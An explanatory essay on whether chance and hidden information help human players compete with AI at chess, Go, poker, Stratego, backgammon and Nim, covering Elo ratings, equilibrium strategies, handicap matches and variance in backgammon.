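# Which games keep human players competitive against AI, and whether chance and hidden information narrow the gap

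## What does it take for a person to be competitive with a machine at a game?

For decades, researchers have tested programs that play games such as chess, Go and poker against strong human players, partly because a game has fixed rules and an undisputed result. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind such programs, Plaat (2026) recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away.

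In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and there are no dice or cards. Many people think this is why machines won, and that luck and hidden information protect human players in other games. Route Fifty's *Technicalities* (July 2007) argued that computers had mastered chess, checkers and backgammon, where nothing is hidden, but that in poker "humans still hold the edge" because computers could not see the other players' cards or read their faces. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue, claimed more narrowly in Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* that private information makes games "much, much harder." Fortune (2019) added that luck and psychology can matter in poker as much as pure reason.

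The belief needs testing because AI keeps beating people at the games that best support it. In October 2026, *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (Guyot, 2026) called Stratego one of the last human refuges while reporting that it had fallen to AI. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-game series between the researchers' program, Ataraxos, and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

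### Winning a game, winning a match, playing without a handicap

Niemeijer won a game, but whether that makes a person competitive depends on the standard. The easiest standard is winning some single games. Visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship also met it, though barely, with 2 wins in 40 games against Ataraxos. A harder standard is finishing level or ahead over a long match. People also ask whether the human needs a handicap, such as extra stones in Go or the removal of an opponent's piece in chess.

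Whether a player is competitive with a stronger opponent can depend on how many games they play. If the stronger player wins 60 percent of games and there are no draws, the weaker one wins 40 percent without a head start, but would win a 101-game match only about 2 percent of the time. A program is superhuman if it does better on average than the best human players, so it can be superhuman and still lose games regularly.

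The poker match behind the 2007 column shows how much a claim that humans are competitive depends on the standard used. Two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, played four rounds of 500 hands against Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, and won two rounds, lost one and drew one. *In Poker Match Against a Machine, Humans Are Better Bluffers* (Markoff, 2007) reports that the humans finished the drawn round slightly behind in money, but the match rules treated small differences as statistical variation. Eslami said of the round they lost that Polaris was "beating me like a drum." A margin of one round in four is weak evidence for a general claim about people and poker.

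### Sorting the games

The games in this debate differ in four properties: chance, hidden information, the number of players, and whether the players talk to each other as part of the game. A chance element is an event that no player controls, such as a dice roll or a shuffle. Hidden information is any fact about the position that one player knows and another does not. Researchers sort games along similar lines because, as *Foundations of Digital Archæoludology* (2019) also says, these properties largely determine which algorithms will work.

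| Game | Chance element | Hidden information | Players | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | None | 2 | None |
| Go | None | None | 2 | None |
| Backgammon | Dice | None | 2 | None |
| Poker (Texas hold'em) | Shuffled deck | Cards in hand | 2 to about 10 | Not part of the rules |
| Stratego | None | Identity of the opponent's pieces | 2 | None |
| Bridge | Shuffled deck | Cards in hand | 4, in two partnerships | Only through bids and cards played |
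| Diplomacy | None once play starts | Orders for the coming turn, private deals | 7 | Central to the game |

In perfect-information games such as chess and Go, every player sees the whole position and all past moves. Backgammon also fits this definition, because neither player sees a dice roll before the other. Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, has no hidden cards, but players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Plaat counts such simultaneous moves as hidden information.

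Poker and bridge have both chance and hidden information, which popular belief tends to treat as one property. Backgammon has chance but no hidden information, and Stratego is the reverse, so these two games are the best for studying each property separately.

### Edge, variance and the Elo rating

A player's edge is how much they outscore an opponent, on average, per game or per hand. If a win scores one point and a loss scores none, someone who wins 60 percent of games has an edge of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a game. Variance measures how widely results scatter around the average. A poker player with a small edge may win $400 in one session and lose $350 in the next.

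For a game that ends in a win or a loss, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. It is 0.25 when the players are evenly matched and 0.09 when one side wins nine times in ten. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) prove in *Seeding for Success* that the source of the uncertainty does not matter. Dice, shuffles and the players' own lapses affect the variance only through p.

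That fits the broad notion of luck that Gilbert and Wells (2018) defend in *Ludometrics*. Besides dice and cards, they count the unpredictability of simultaneous choices and variation in human performance, so even chess has some luck by their definition. They include these sources because a definition limited to dice and cards would imply that rock-paper-scissors has no luck, even though a novice often beats an experienced player at it.

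The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, a number assigned to each player so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and the stronger player should score 1/1.56, or 64 percent. For 400 points the sum is 1/1.1, or 91 percent. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 99 percent, which leaves the weaker player about one point in a hundred games. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which gives 64, 92 and 100 percent for the same gaps.

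The formula can also estimate a rating gap from a score. Ataraxos scored 85 percent against Niemeijer, counting draws as half, which corresponds to a gap of about 300 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only twenty games. Ratings are also relative to the group of players who produced them, so one can't safely compare a human's rating with that of a program that has only played other programs.

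### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Much of the theory behind these programs concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess is one, since a win for White is a loss for Black. Poker between two people is also zero-sum if the house takes no fee, because every chip one player wins comes from the other. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, count two-player poker as zero-sum, though Plaat lists poker as non-zero-sum.

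Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of why random play can be good. Anyone who always plays rock will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which means choosing moves at random with set probabilities, here one third each. If a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the player's average score is then ⅓(+1) + ⅓(0) + ⅓(−1) = 0, whatever the opponent plays. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

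The minimax theorem extends the idea to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average result when the first player uses mixed strategy x and the second uses y. The theorem states that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V.

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent responds as harmfully as possible; on the right, the second player commits first. The two sides are equal, so announcing one's probabilities in advance is no disadvantage. Their shared value, V, is called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy secures an average of at least V in the first seat and at least −V in the second, whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats therefore cannot lose on average.

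The guarantee applies only on average, so a player following the strategy can still lose a single game. It also does not depend on reading the opponent. A program close to equilibrium does not need to see faces or notice nervous habits, which removes much of the 2007 column's argument, although finding such a strategy for poker took years of work. The guarantee holds for people as well, so someone who could carry out an equilibrium strategy would at least break even on average against any machine. Most adults can do this at tic-tac-toe, but nobody can at chess or Go.

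In rock-paper-scissors, a player using an equilibrium strategy can only expect to break even. In larger games, an equilibrium strategy can win because opponents make mistakes, even though it doesn't set out to exploit them. Brown and Sandholm point out that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find an opponent's weaknesses. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees at least breaking even on average, because players who each work out an equilibrium separately may end up with a combination of strategies that is not an equilibrium.

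Programs approach equilibrium play in two main ways, self-play and search. In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself. Pluribus, for example, began by playing at random and used no records of human games. In search, the program examines possible continuations during the game before choosing a move, as when a chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches.

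### Noise, limits and difficulty

People who say that dice or hidden cards "help" the human side may mean any of several effects, only some of which would keep a person level with a machine.

A feature of a game may add noise, so that the weaker side wins more single games. Goodman and colleagues measured this by having equally strong programs play 200 batches of 1,000 games, fixing the shuffles and dice rolls in advance so that every game in a batch had the same starting point. In Connect 4, which has no chance element, the first player's win rate varied by 8 percentage points between batches, about what sampling error would produce. It varied by 32 points in the card game Dominion and ranged from 0 to 100 percent in poker. The poker result overstates the effect of the deal in an ordinary session, because players had so few chips that a game often lasted one hand.

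In nearly all the games Goodman and colleagues tested, the shuffle mattered more as the players became more skilled, since good players waste fewer good hands. This result applies to players of equal skill, and a program that moved at random still did badly in the games where luck mattered most. Organisers can cancel much of the luck by playing each deal twice with the seats swapped. The 2007 poker match did this by giving Eslami the cards that the computer held against Laak. In Goodman and colleagues' poker games, this method cut the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113.

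A feature of a game may instead limit the largest possible edge. Two competent players of tic-tac-toe draw every game, so no machine can beat a careful person at it. Chance can impose a milder limit. Suppose the deal in a card game decides 40 games in every 100 no matter how anyone plays, and splits them evenly. A perfect player then wins at most 80 of the 100, and the largest possible edge is 0.6 instead of 1. Playing more games averages out noise but doesn't change this limit. A player with an edge of 0.6 still wins any long match, so only a limit close to zero would protect a weaker player over many games.

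One way to gauge how much room a game leaves for skill is to find the longest line of players in which each beats the next at least 60 percent of the time. Gilbert and Wells, who take the idea from a 2012 book on game design, suggest 10 to 15 players for chess and 2 or 3 for the dice game Yahtzee. The chess figure looks low, because a 60 percent score is worth about 70 Elo points and Plaat puts a beginner near 800 and a professional near 2400, which leaves room for more than 20 players. Either chess figure is still well above Yahtzee's. Gilbert and Wells classify poker as high in both luck and skill, so a game with a lot of luck can still leave much room for skill.

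Finally, a feature may make good play hard for a machine to learn, as hidden information does. In chess, a program can look for the move that leads to the best position. In poker or Stratego, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces, because the opponent has to reason about that. Earlier methods had to track the possible hands or arrangements of pieces, so they needed more computation as the number grew. Texas hold'em has 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible starting hands. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible piece configurations in Stratego at more than 10^33. This difficulty can hold machines back for decades, but it depends on the methods available at the time. A better algorithm can remove it without any change to the rules, but no algorithm can beat sound play at tic-tac-toe.

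### Which machine?

"AI" can mean two different kinds of opponent. Purpose-built systems, such as Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Ataraxos, are made for one game or one family of games. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can play games they weren't built for. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes public contests in which these models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk and accuse one another while some hide which side they are on. A person who beats a general-purpose model at poker can't infer from that how they would do against Pluribus, a purpose-built poker system.

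The distinction matters most for unfamiliar games. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that when a language model plays a game that is new to it, "the result is almost certain failure." According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, their argument is mainly about how fast a player learns, and it concerns video games more than card or board games. They propose testing whether one system can win all of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no prior training on any of them and no more practice than a person would need.

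## How do the best humans fare when there is no chance and nothing is hidden?

When machines first beat the champions of chess and Go, humans could still win games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol more clearly in 2016, by 4–1, but Lee won the fourth game after losing the first three, and said he would not trade that win "for anything else in the world" (Fortune, 2016). The next year Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to an improved AlphaGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course for amateurs, takes it as settled that humans can't compete with top programs on even terms.

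The gap in chess looks just as large. No human has ever held a FIDE rating of 2900, and the strongest chess programs are rated above 3600 on computer chess rating lists. By the Elo formula, a 700-point gap gives the program an expected score of 98 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of ratings come from separate pools with very few games between them.

### Why a handicap measures the gap better

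Even games don't help much once one side wins all of them. Rearranged, the Elo formula gives the rating gap as

d = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

where S is the stronger side's score as a fraction of the points available. If S is 1, there is no finite answer. A player with a one-in-four chance in each game would lose ten in a row about 6 percent of the time, and a player with a one-in-a-million chance would do so almost every time. Ten defeats alone can't show which of the two is at the board.

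Organisers can use a handicap to measure the stronger side's edge, adjusting the weaker side's head start until each side wins about half the games. The head start is measured in points of territory in Go and in missing pieces in chess.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, won two of three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source program that many professionals train with. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Go players score points mainly for the territory they surround. White normally receives about seven points for moving second, but KataGo, playing White, received half a point.

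A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), put the value of this head start at about 17 points. Another, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), put it at 18.5 and gave Shin a 99 percent chance of winning from the opening position. That percentage assumes both sides play equally well from then on. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

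*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reported that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview that KataGo made a strange move almost at once, and that Shin concluded it would play to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. According to Morse, Shin defended too much, then attacked too much to make up for it, and lost a fight in the centre.

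For the second game, Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He opened with a long, well-known sequence of corner moves that fills a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse told Lantz that Shin had memorised the correct replies, many of them from KataGo, and that KataGo's calculations don't account for what an opponent has memorised. According to 羊城晚报, Shin said afterwards that midway through the game he had thought he would lose. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

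The third game had almost no heavy fighting. Shin attacked at move 80, built a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre, turned it into territory and won by 11.5 points.

A human player who starts a fight may be bluffing or may have miscalculated. 羊城晚报 noted that when a top program starts one, or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost sure that the follow-up works. Morse thinks that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did in this match, but that KataGo was better at judging which of several good-looking positions was worth more. This is one teacher's opinion, though it would help explain why a simpler board suited Shin.

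### How much do three games show?

The result suggests that a handicap of about two stones evened the games between Shin and KataGo under these conditions, though this is a loose estimate. Professionals regularly play casual games against FineArt, another strong program, with the same handicap and a minute for each move. Morse told Lantz that FineArt wins about 90 percent of them, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best players. If Shin's chance in each game had been 10 percent, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time. His chance was probably higher, either because he is stronger than the usual opponent or because the conditions were more favorable.

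KataGo's settings probably helped Shin. The program has a mode for handicap games, which its developers trained by pitting a version with more search against one with less. In that mode, KataGo chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Morse said that KataGo played this match with some of those features turned down, and that the sponsors may strengthen the settings next year. Shin noticed the effect. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* relays his remark that "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect" and his explanation that it would not gamble even when it was behind.

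The same article subtracts the winning margins from the head start and estimates that KataGo outplayed Shin by at least 18 points in the first game, about 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. It concludes that the gap depends on the human's style, which may be true, but it concedes that three games can't establish this. The margins are also a poor measure of skill, because a player who is comfortably ahead will often give up a few points for safety. Morse did a similar calculation for the third game and found that Shin might have kept it close with only the advantage of moving first, but said he didn't believe the result.

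Some headlines left out the two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention it, and neither does 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), which calls the result a "human victory" over the AI god of Go. 观察者网 put the two stones at the start of its headline. A reader who didn't know about the stones would conclude that the best human is now level with the machine, but the match showed roughly how large a head start he needs. According to Live in the Future, Shin said, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point."

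### Chess engines that start without a piece

An ordinary chess program is badly suited to starting a game without a knight or a rook. It evaluates each move against the opponent's best replies, and against those the game is lost, so it has little basis for choosing the moves that a human will find hardest.

The team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, has built versions for handicap chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in these games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension. To get winning chances, the program often has to make its position worse, for example by giving up two more pawns. Sadler found that the version that starts without a knight scored 92 percent over one month, in more than 1,100 online games against opponents with an average rating of 2389.

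Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players, played several of these versions in 2025. He lost 14–2 in blitz, with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, when Leela started without a knight. Larry Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, suggested that a rook would be the right handicap for Nakamura at that speed. Nakamura then lost a 14-game blitz match 9½–4½ when Leela started without a rook. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, wrote that Nakamura was surprised to lose, and that he drew a match of even faster games when Leela started without a queen.

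His results were not unusual for a top player. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) tallies the blitz games Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, probably including Nakamura's. It also reports on a slower event held in November 2025.

| Leela starts without | Speed | Human side | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 16 | 88% |
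| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | Blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | Slow (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) | Jerusalem field, average rating 2166 | 31 | 71% |

An extra rook at the start is a winning advantage with correct play, so each point Leela scored came from human mistakes. In all five human wins in Jerusalem, the human played with at least 97 percent accuracy, measured against the moves of another engine, Stockfish. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent accuracy. Most of the losses came from complicated tactics that players of this level can usually see given enough time.

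People do much better in slow games. In the Jerusalem event, Leela still moved at blitz speed, on home computers that ran up to 12 games at once. The Leela Chess Zero team used its score there to calculate a performance rating of 2321 for Leela without a rook, compared with 2909 in the blitz games. The effect of a chess handicap therefore depends on the time limit, and the handicap is hard to interpret when the limit isn't given.

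For slow games, the team estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If that is right, a player rated 2800 would be a clear favourite with an extra knight, so the very best humans would need less than a knight to break even. The knight estimate is weakly supported, since the event included only two such games. Leela won both, one of them against the highest-rated player in the field.

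The handicaps at which humans and engines break even are also growing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen, and the human without only a knight.

### A losing position that Go programs don't recognise

Shin and Nakamura tried to beat the machine by playing well. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, instead beat KataGo with a strategy that would fail against a competent human. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that he won 14 of 15 games without a handicap.

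Pelrine's method came from a program that FAR AI, a research organisation, had trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. The program played more than a million games against KataGo. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* describes how Pelrine slowly built a large ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups while making moves in the corners as a distraction. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, so the ring was a serious threat. KataGo didn't defend the group even when the ring was nearly complete. Pelrine said the method was not especially hard for a human to learn, and he also used it to beat another program, Leela Zero.

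An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to anyone. KataGo plays far better than any professional in ordinary games, but it won only one of 15 games against an amateur, so its strategy is far from equilibrium. Self-play probably allowed the weakness to survive. A program that plays copies of itself mostly encounters positions that those copies produce, and these are unlikely to include a slow encirclement that any attentive opponent would stop.

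People have tried to fix the weakness. Volunteers look for positions that KataGo misreads so that its developers can add them to the training, as Morse told Lantz. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained programs on hand-built examples of the ring, trained them over many rounds against new attackers, and tried a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but attackers newly trained against them beat them all, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

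Pelrine's wins are still weak evidence that people can keep up with AI at Go. He needed a computer to find his strategy, and it doesn't help a professional who plays normal, good moves against KataGo. His wins do show that a superhuman program can lose repeatedly to one particular strategy.

### A children's game that self-play learns badly

Go is too complex for anyone to know the best move in most positions, so it is hard to say how far KataGo is from perfect play. Nim is simple enough for a program's moves to be checked against perfect play. In the usual version, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins.

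The complete solution uses binary numbers. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5 matches:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column holds an even number of 1s, the player about to move loses against correct play. Here the twos column holds an odd number, so the player to move can win by making it even. Taking two matches from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. The opponent's next move changes only one heap, so it makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. Every column is also even when no matches are left, so the player who follows this rule takes the last match.

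In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Bei Zhou and Søren Riis tested whether a machine could learn to play Nim well from self-play. They built a system modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by combining self-play, a neural network and search. In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available, and by the Sprague–Grundy theorem every position is equivalent to a heap of Nim.

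The system could learn small boards, but with more matches on the board it missed winning moves in many positions, even after heavy training. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that the system's predictions of who was winning on these larger boards were close to random guesses.

Zhou and Riis trace the difficulty to parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even. Adding one match to a heap can turn a won position into a lost one, and knowing only part of the position, even most of it, gives no hint of who is winning. Neural networks learn most easily when similar positions have similar values, as they often do in chess and Go. Self-play makes the problem worse because the system learns which positions are good from who went on to win, and while its play is still poor, the side in the losing position often wins.

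Zhou and Riis describe such a system as a champion that has not become an expert. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) takes up this distinction in its own tests of whether self-play can reach perfect play. As a remedy, Riis has since proposed showing the network several successive positions instead of only the current one.

A programmer can write Nim's binary rule in a few lines, and the resulting program will never make a mistake. The failure is limited to one method of learning, but the strongest Go programs use that method, and Nim has no dice and nothing hidden. Perfect information therefore does not guarantee that a machine will dominate. A person who knows the rule can play Nim as well as any machine can. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess or Go, so both people and programs have to rely on judgement and calculation, and the programs are better at the two combined.

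## Do dice reduce the machine's advantage or only make it harder to see?

Backgammon is the natural test because it has dice but no hidden information. The two players roll dice to move their checkers, fifteen each, in opposite directions along a track. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start, and the first player to take all their own checkers off the board wins.

A normal win scores one point. A gammon, in which the loser hasn't taken off any checkers, scores two. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stakes. The opponent either concedes at the current stake or plays on at the higher one with the sole right to make the next double.

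### The weaker player wins in 1979

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, the new world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, played a seven-point match against BKG 9.8, a program Hans Berliner had developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The winner would take $5,000. BKG won 7–1, eighteen years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess.

In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) wrote that analysis of the games confirmed that Villa was "certainly the better player" than his program, BKG. Villa made no serious errors. BKG made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad, though only one came when it could do much harm. It also accepted a double in the third game that experts thought it should have declined, but a lucky finish rescued it. BKG had somewhat better dice overall.

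Berliner also gave BKG each of the 80 positions in which Villa had a real choice. The program picked Villa's move in 51 of them. In the 29 where it chose differently, Berliner judged BKG's move clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and he left the other 21 for stronger players to judge.

The match lasted only five games. BKG won four, and doubled stakes added to its score. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one-in-three chance in such a match against a world-class opponent. The bookmakers offered 3 to 2 on the program, which implies a chance of at most 40 percent. So the result was a mild upset, and it is weak evidence of whether machines had caught up with people in 1979.

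### TD-Gammon and its narrow losses

Machines did catch up in the 1990s, with a program that learned mostly by playing itself. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon around a neural network that looks at a position and estimates how the game will end. The "TD" stands for temporal difference, a way of learning from the change between one estimate and the next. In its simplest version, after each move the program changes every weight w in the network by

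Δw = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × ∂Yₜ/∂w

where Yₜ is the estimate at turn t and α is a small constant. If the next position looks better than the network expected, the update raises its estimate for the earlier one. At the end of the game the true result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁, and over many games that information works its way back to the opening.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon network that began with random weights, so it played randomly and its early games could last thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy checkers and protect its own. A version given only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Later versions also used some hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, and looked a move or two ahead.

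TD-Gammon lost every one of these series against leading players, always by a small margin:

| Year | Opponents | Games | TD-Gammon's net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 1992 | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 |
| 1993 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |
| 1998 | Davis | 100 | −8 |

TD-Gammon lost to Davis by 8 points in 1998, even though it appears to have chosen its moves better. Analysts checked the moves with rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. By that measure, TD-Gammon lost 0.05 points a game through its choice of moves, while Davis lost 0.18. But TD-Gammon also offered a bad double in one game, which it lost by a gammon, for 32 points.

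The 1979 program won despite playing worse, and the 1998 program lost despite choosing better moves. In 1993, Robertie thought TD-Gammon would be the favorite in a long session, partly because it never got tired or careless. Tesauro wrote in *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) that with shallow look-ahead, TD-Gammon surpassed even the best human players.

### How long can luck hide an edge?

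Suppose the stronger player has an edge of μ points a game, and that results scatter around this average with a standard deviation of σ, the square root of the variance. Over n independent games the stronger player expects to gain nμ points. Luck grows more slowly, because good and bad games partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. If the total roughly follows a bell curve, the chance that the weaker player is ahead after n games is

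Φ(−nμ / (σ√n)) = Φ(−μ√n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √n means that to detect an edge half as large, one needs four times as many games.

A σ of about 3 points is realistic for backgammon with doubling. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) reports matches of two million and ten million games between programs, with margins of error that imply a σ of 2.8 to 3.1. Strehl capped each game at 128 points so that a few games with very high stakes would not dominate the average.

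With a standard deviation of 3 points a game, luck typically shifts the total by about 30 points over 100 games and about 19 over 40. TD-Gammon's four losses were all smaller than these shifts. If TD-Gammon had an edge of 0.13 points a game over Davis, as the analysis of their moves suggests, Davis still had about a one-in-three chance of finishing ahead. Any mistakes TD-Gammon made with the doubling cube would raise his chances further. The 1998 score is therefore no reason to think that people were still better at backgammon.

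### Counting mistakes instead of points

Players now get around the dice by grading decisions. The equity of a position is the number of points a player can expect to win from it on average, and a mistake costs the difference in equity between the best move and the one played. The standard grade is the performance rating, or PR:

PR = 500 × total equity lost / number of unforced decisions

In backgammon, a lower performance rating (PR) is better. PR is usually calculated with eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program, and a PR of 0 means that the program found no mistakes. According to Strehl, the body that awards backgammon titles requires a PR of 4 or lower for "Grand Master" and 2.5 or lower for "Super Grand Master," a title that only two living players hold. Players generally regard a PR below about 2 as superhuman.

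Programs passed that mark long ago. eXtreme Gammon's *Independent Studies* includes a 2012 comparison by Michael Depreli, who collected every decision on which the leading programs disagreed in 500 games and used long rollouts to determine the best play. The strongest setting of eXtreme Gammon 2 had a PR of 0.11, and even the weakest program in the table had 1.24. These figures probably favor eXtreme Gammon a little, since it also did the rollouts. Its evaluations can also be wrong. Strehl describes a position in which eXtreme Gammon rates a move as a large blunder, while rollouts with Strehl's own program strongly favor that move.

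A human with a PR of 3, better than the grandmaster standard, loses 3/500 = 0.006 points per decision against a nearly perfect program. If we assume 25 real decisions a game, the program's edge is 0.15 points a game. With σ at 3, the human has a Φ(−0.5), or about 31 percent, chance of being ahead after 100 games. After 1,000 games the chance is Φ(−1.58), or about 6 percent.

The figure of 25 decisions is an assumption. Depreli's totals imply about 36 decisions a game, or 18 for each player. In Strehl's matches, each extra point of PR lowered a program's score by about 0.06 points a game, which corresponds to 30 decisions. The difference between 18 and 30 probably comes from doubling, because PR measures mistakes relative to the current stake, so a mistake made after a double loses more actual points. The table gives the human's chance of being ahead under each assumption.

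| Games played | 18 decisions | 25 decisions | 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 44% | 42% |
| 100 | 36% | 31% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6% | 3% |

A grandmaster who plays ten games against the world's best program has nearly an even chance of coming out ahead. Someone who watched a hundred such games might well conclude that the two were equally strong.

Correcting the results for luck shows the edge in fewer games. After each roll, a program estimates how much better or worse the position is than it would be after an average roll. It adds up these differences and subtracts the total from the final score. The correction averages zero over many games, so it doesn't favor either side even if the program's estimates are imperfect. Strehl notes that with a strong program the correction can cut the variance by a factor of ten or more, so a hundred games measure the edge as precisely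 as a thousand uncorrected ones.

### Is the edge itself smaller?

The dice hide the machine's advantage, but the advantage is also small, at 0.15 points a game. By the same formula, the program would win about 52 percent of single games, though the bell curve is a crude approximation for one game. That is a gap of about 14 Elo points, compared with about 700 between the best chess engines and the best humans.

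A mistake in backgammon rarely decides the game, whereas a single bad move in chess can turn a certain draw into a certain loss. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) took positions from games their program had played against itself and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. As long as the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 percent. Their program was only moderately good, and they acknowledge that reversals might be rarer between stronger players.

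Even with dice, differences in skill can produce large differences in results. Tesauro reported in 1995 that most commercial programs, which played at a weak intermediate level, lost well over a point a game to world-class humans. That is at least six times the gap between our grandmaster and perfect play, so the best humans are much closer to perfect play than to those programs.

They had help from computer programs. For about thirty years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always used a play called slotting, which risks leaving a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point next turn. TD-Gammon's rollouts favored a safer move. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. Rollouts of Robertie's 1993 games estimated that his mistakes lost him about 0.27 points a game, compared with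 0.15 in the example above. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different evaluators, but it is consistent with players having learned from the programs.

Dice reduce the machine's advantage and also make it harder to see. They make each mistake less damaging, which narrows the gap between a grandmaster and a machine, and they add so much noise that it takes hundreds or thousands of games to detect the gap that remains.

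### What a narrow range of ratings can and can't show

Another way to judge how much luck a game contains is to measure how widely its players' ratings vary. Ratings spread out when skill decides most games, because good players pull far ahead of bad ones, and bunch together when luck decides most games. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) describes a study by the economists Peter Dürsch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler, who used more than four million online games to compute Elo-style ratings for chess, poker and skat, a German card game for three.

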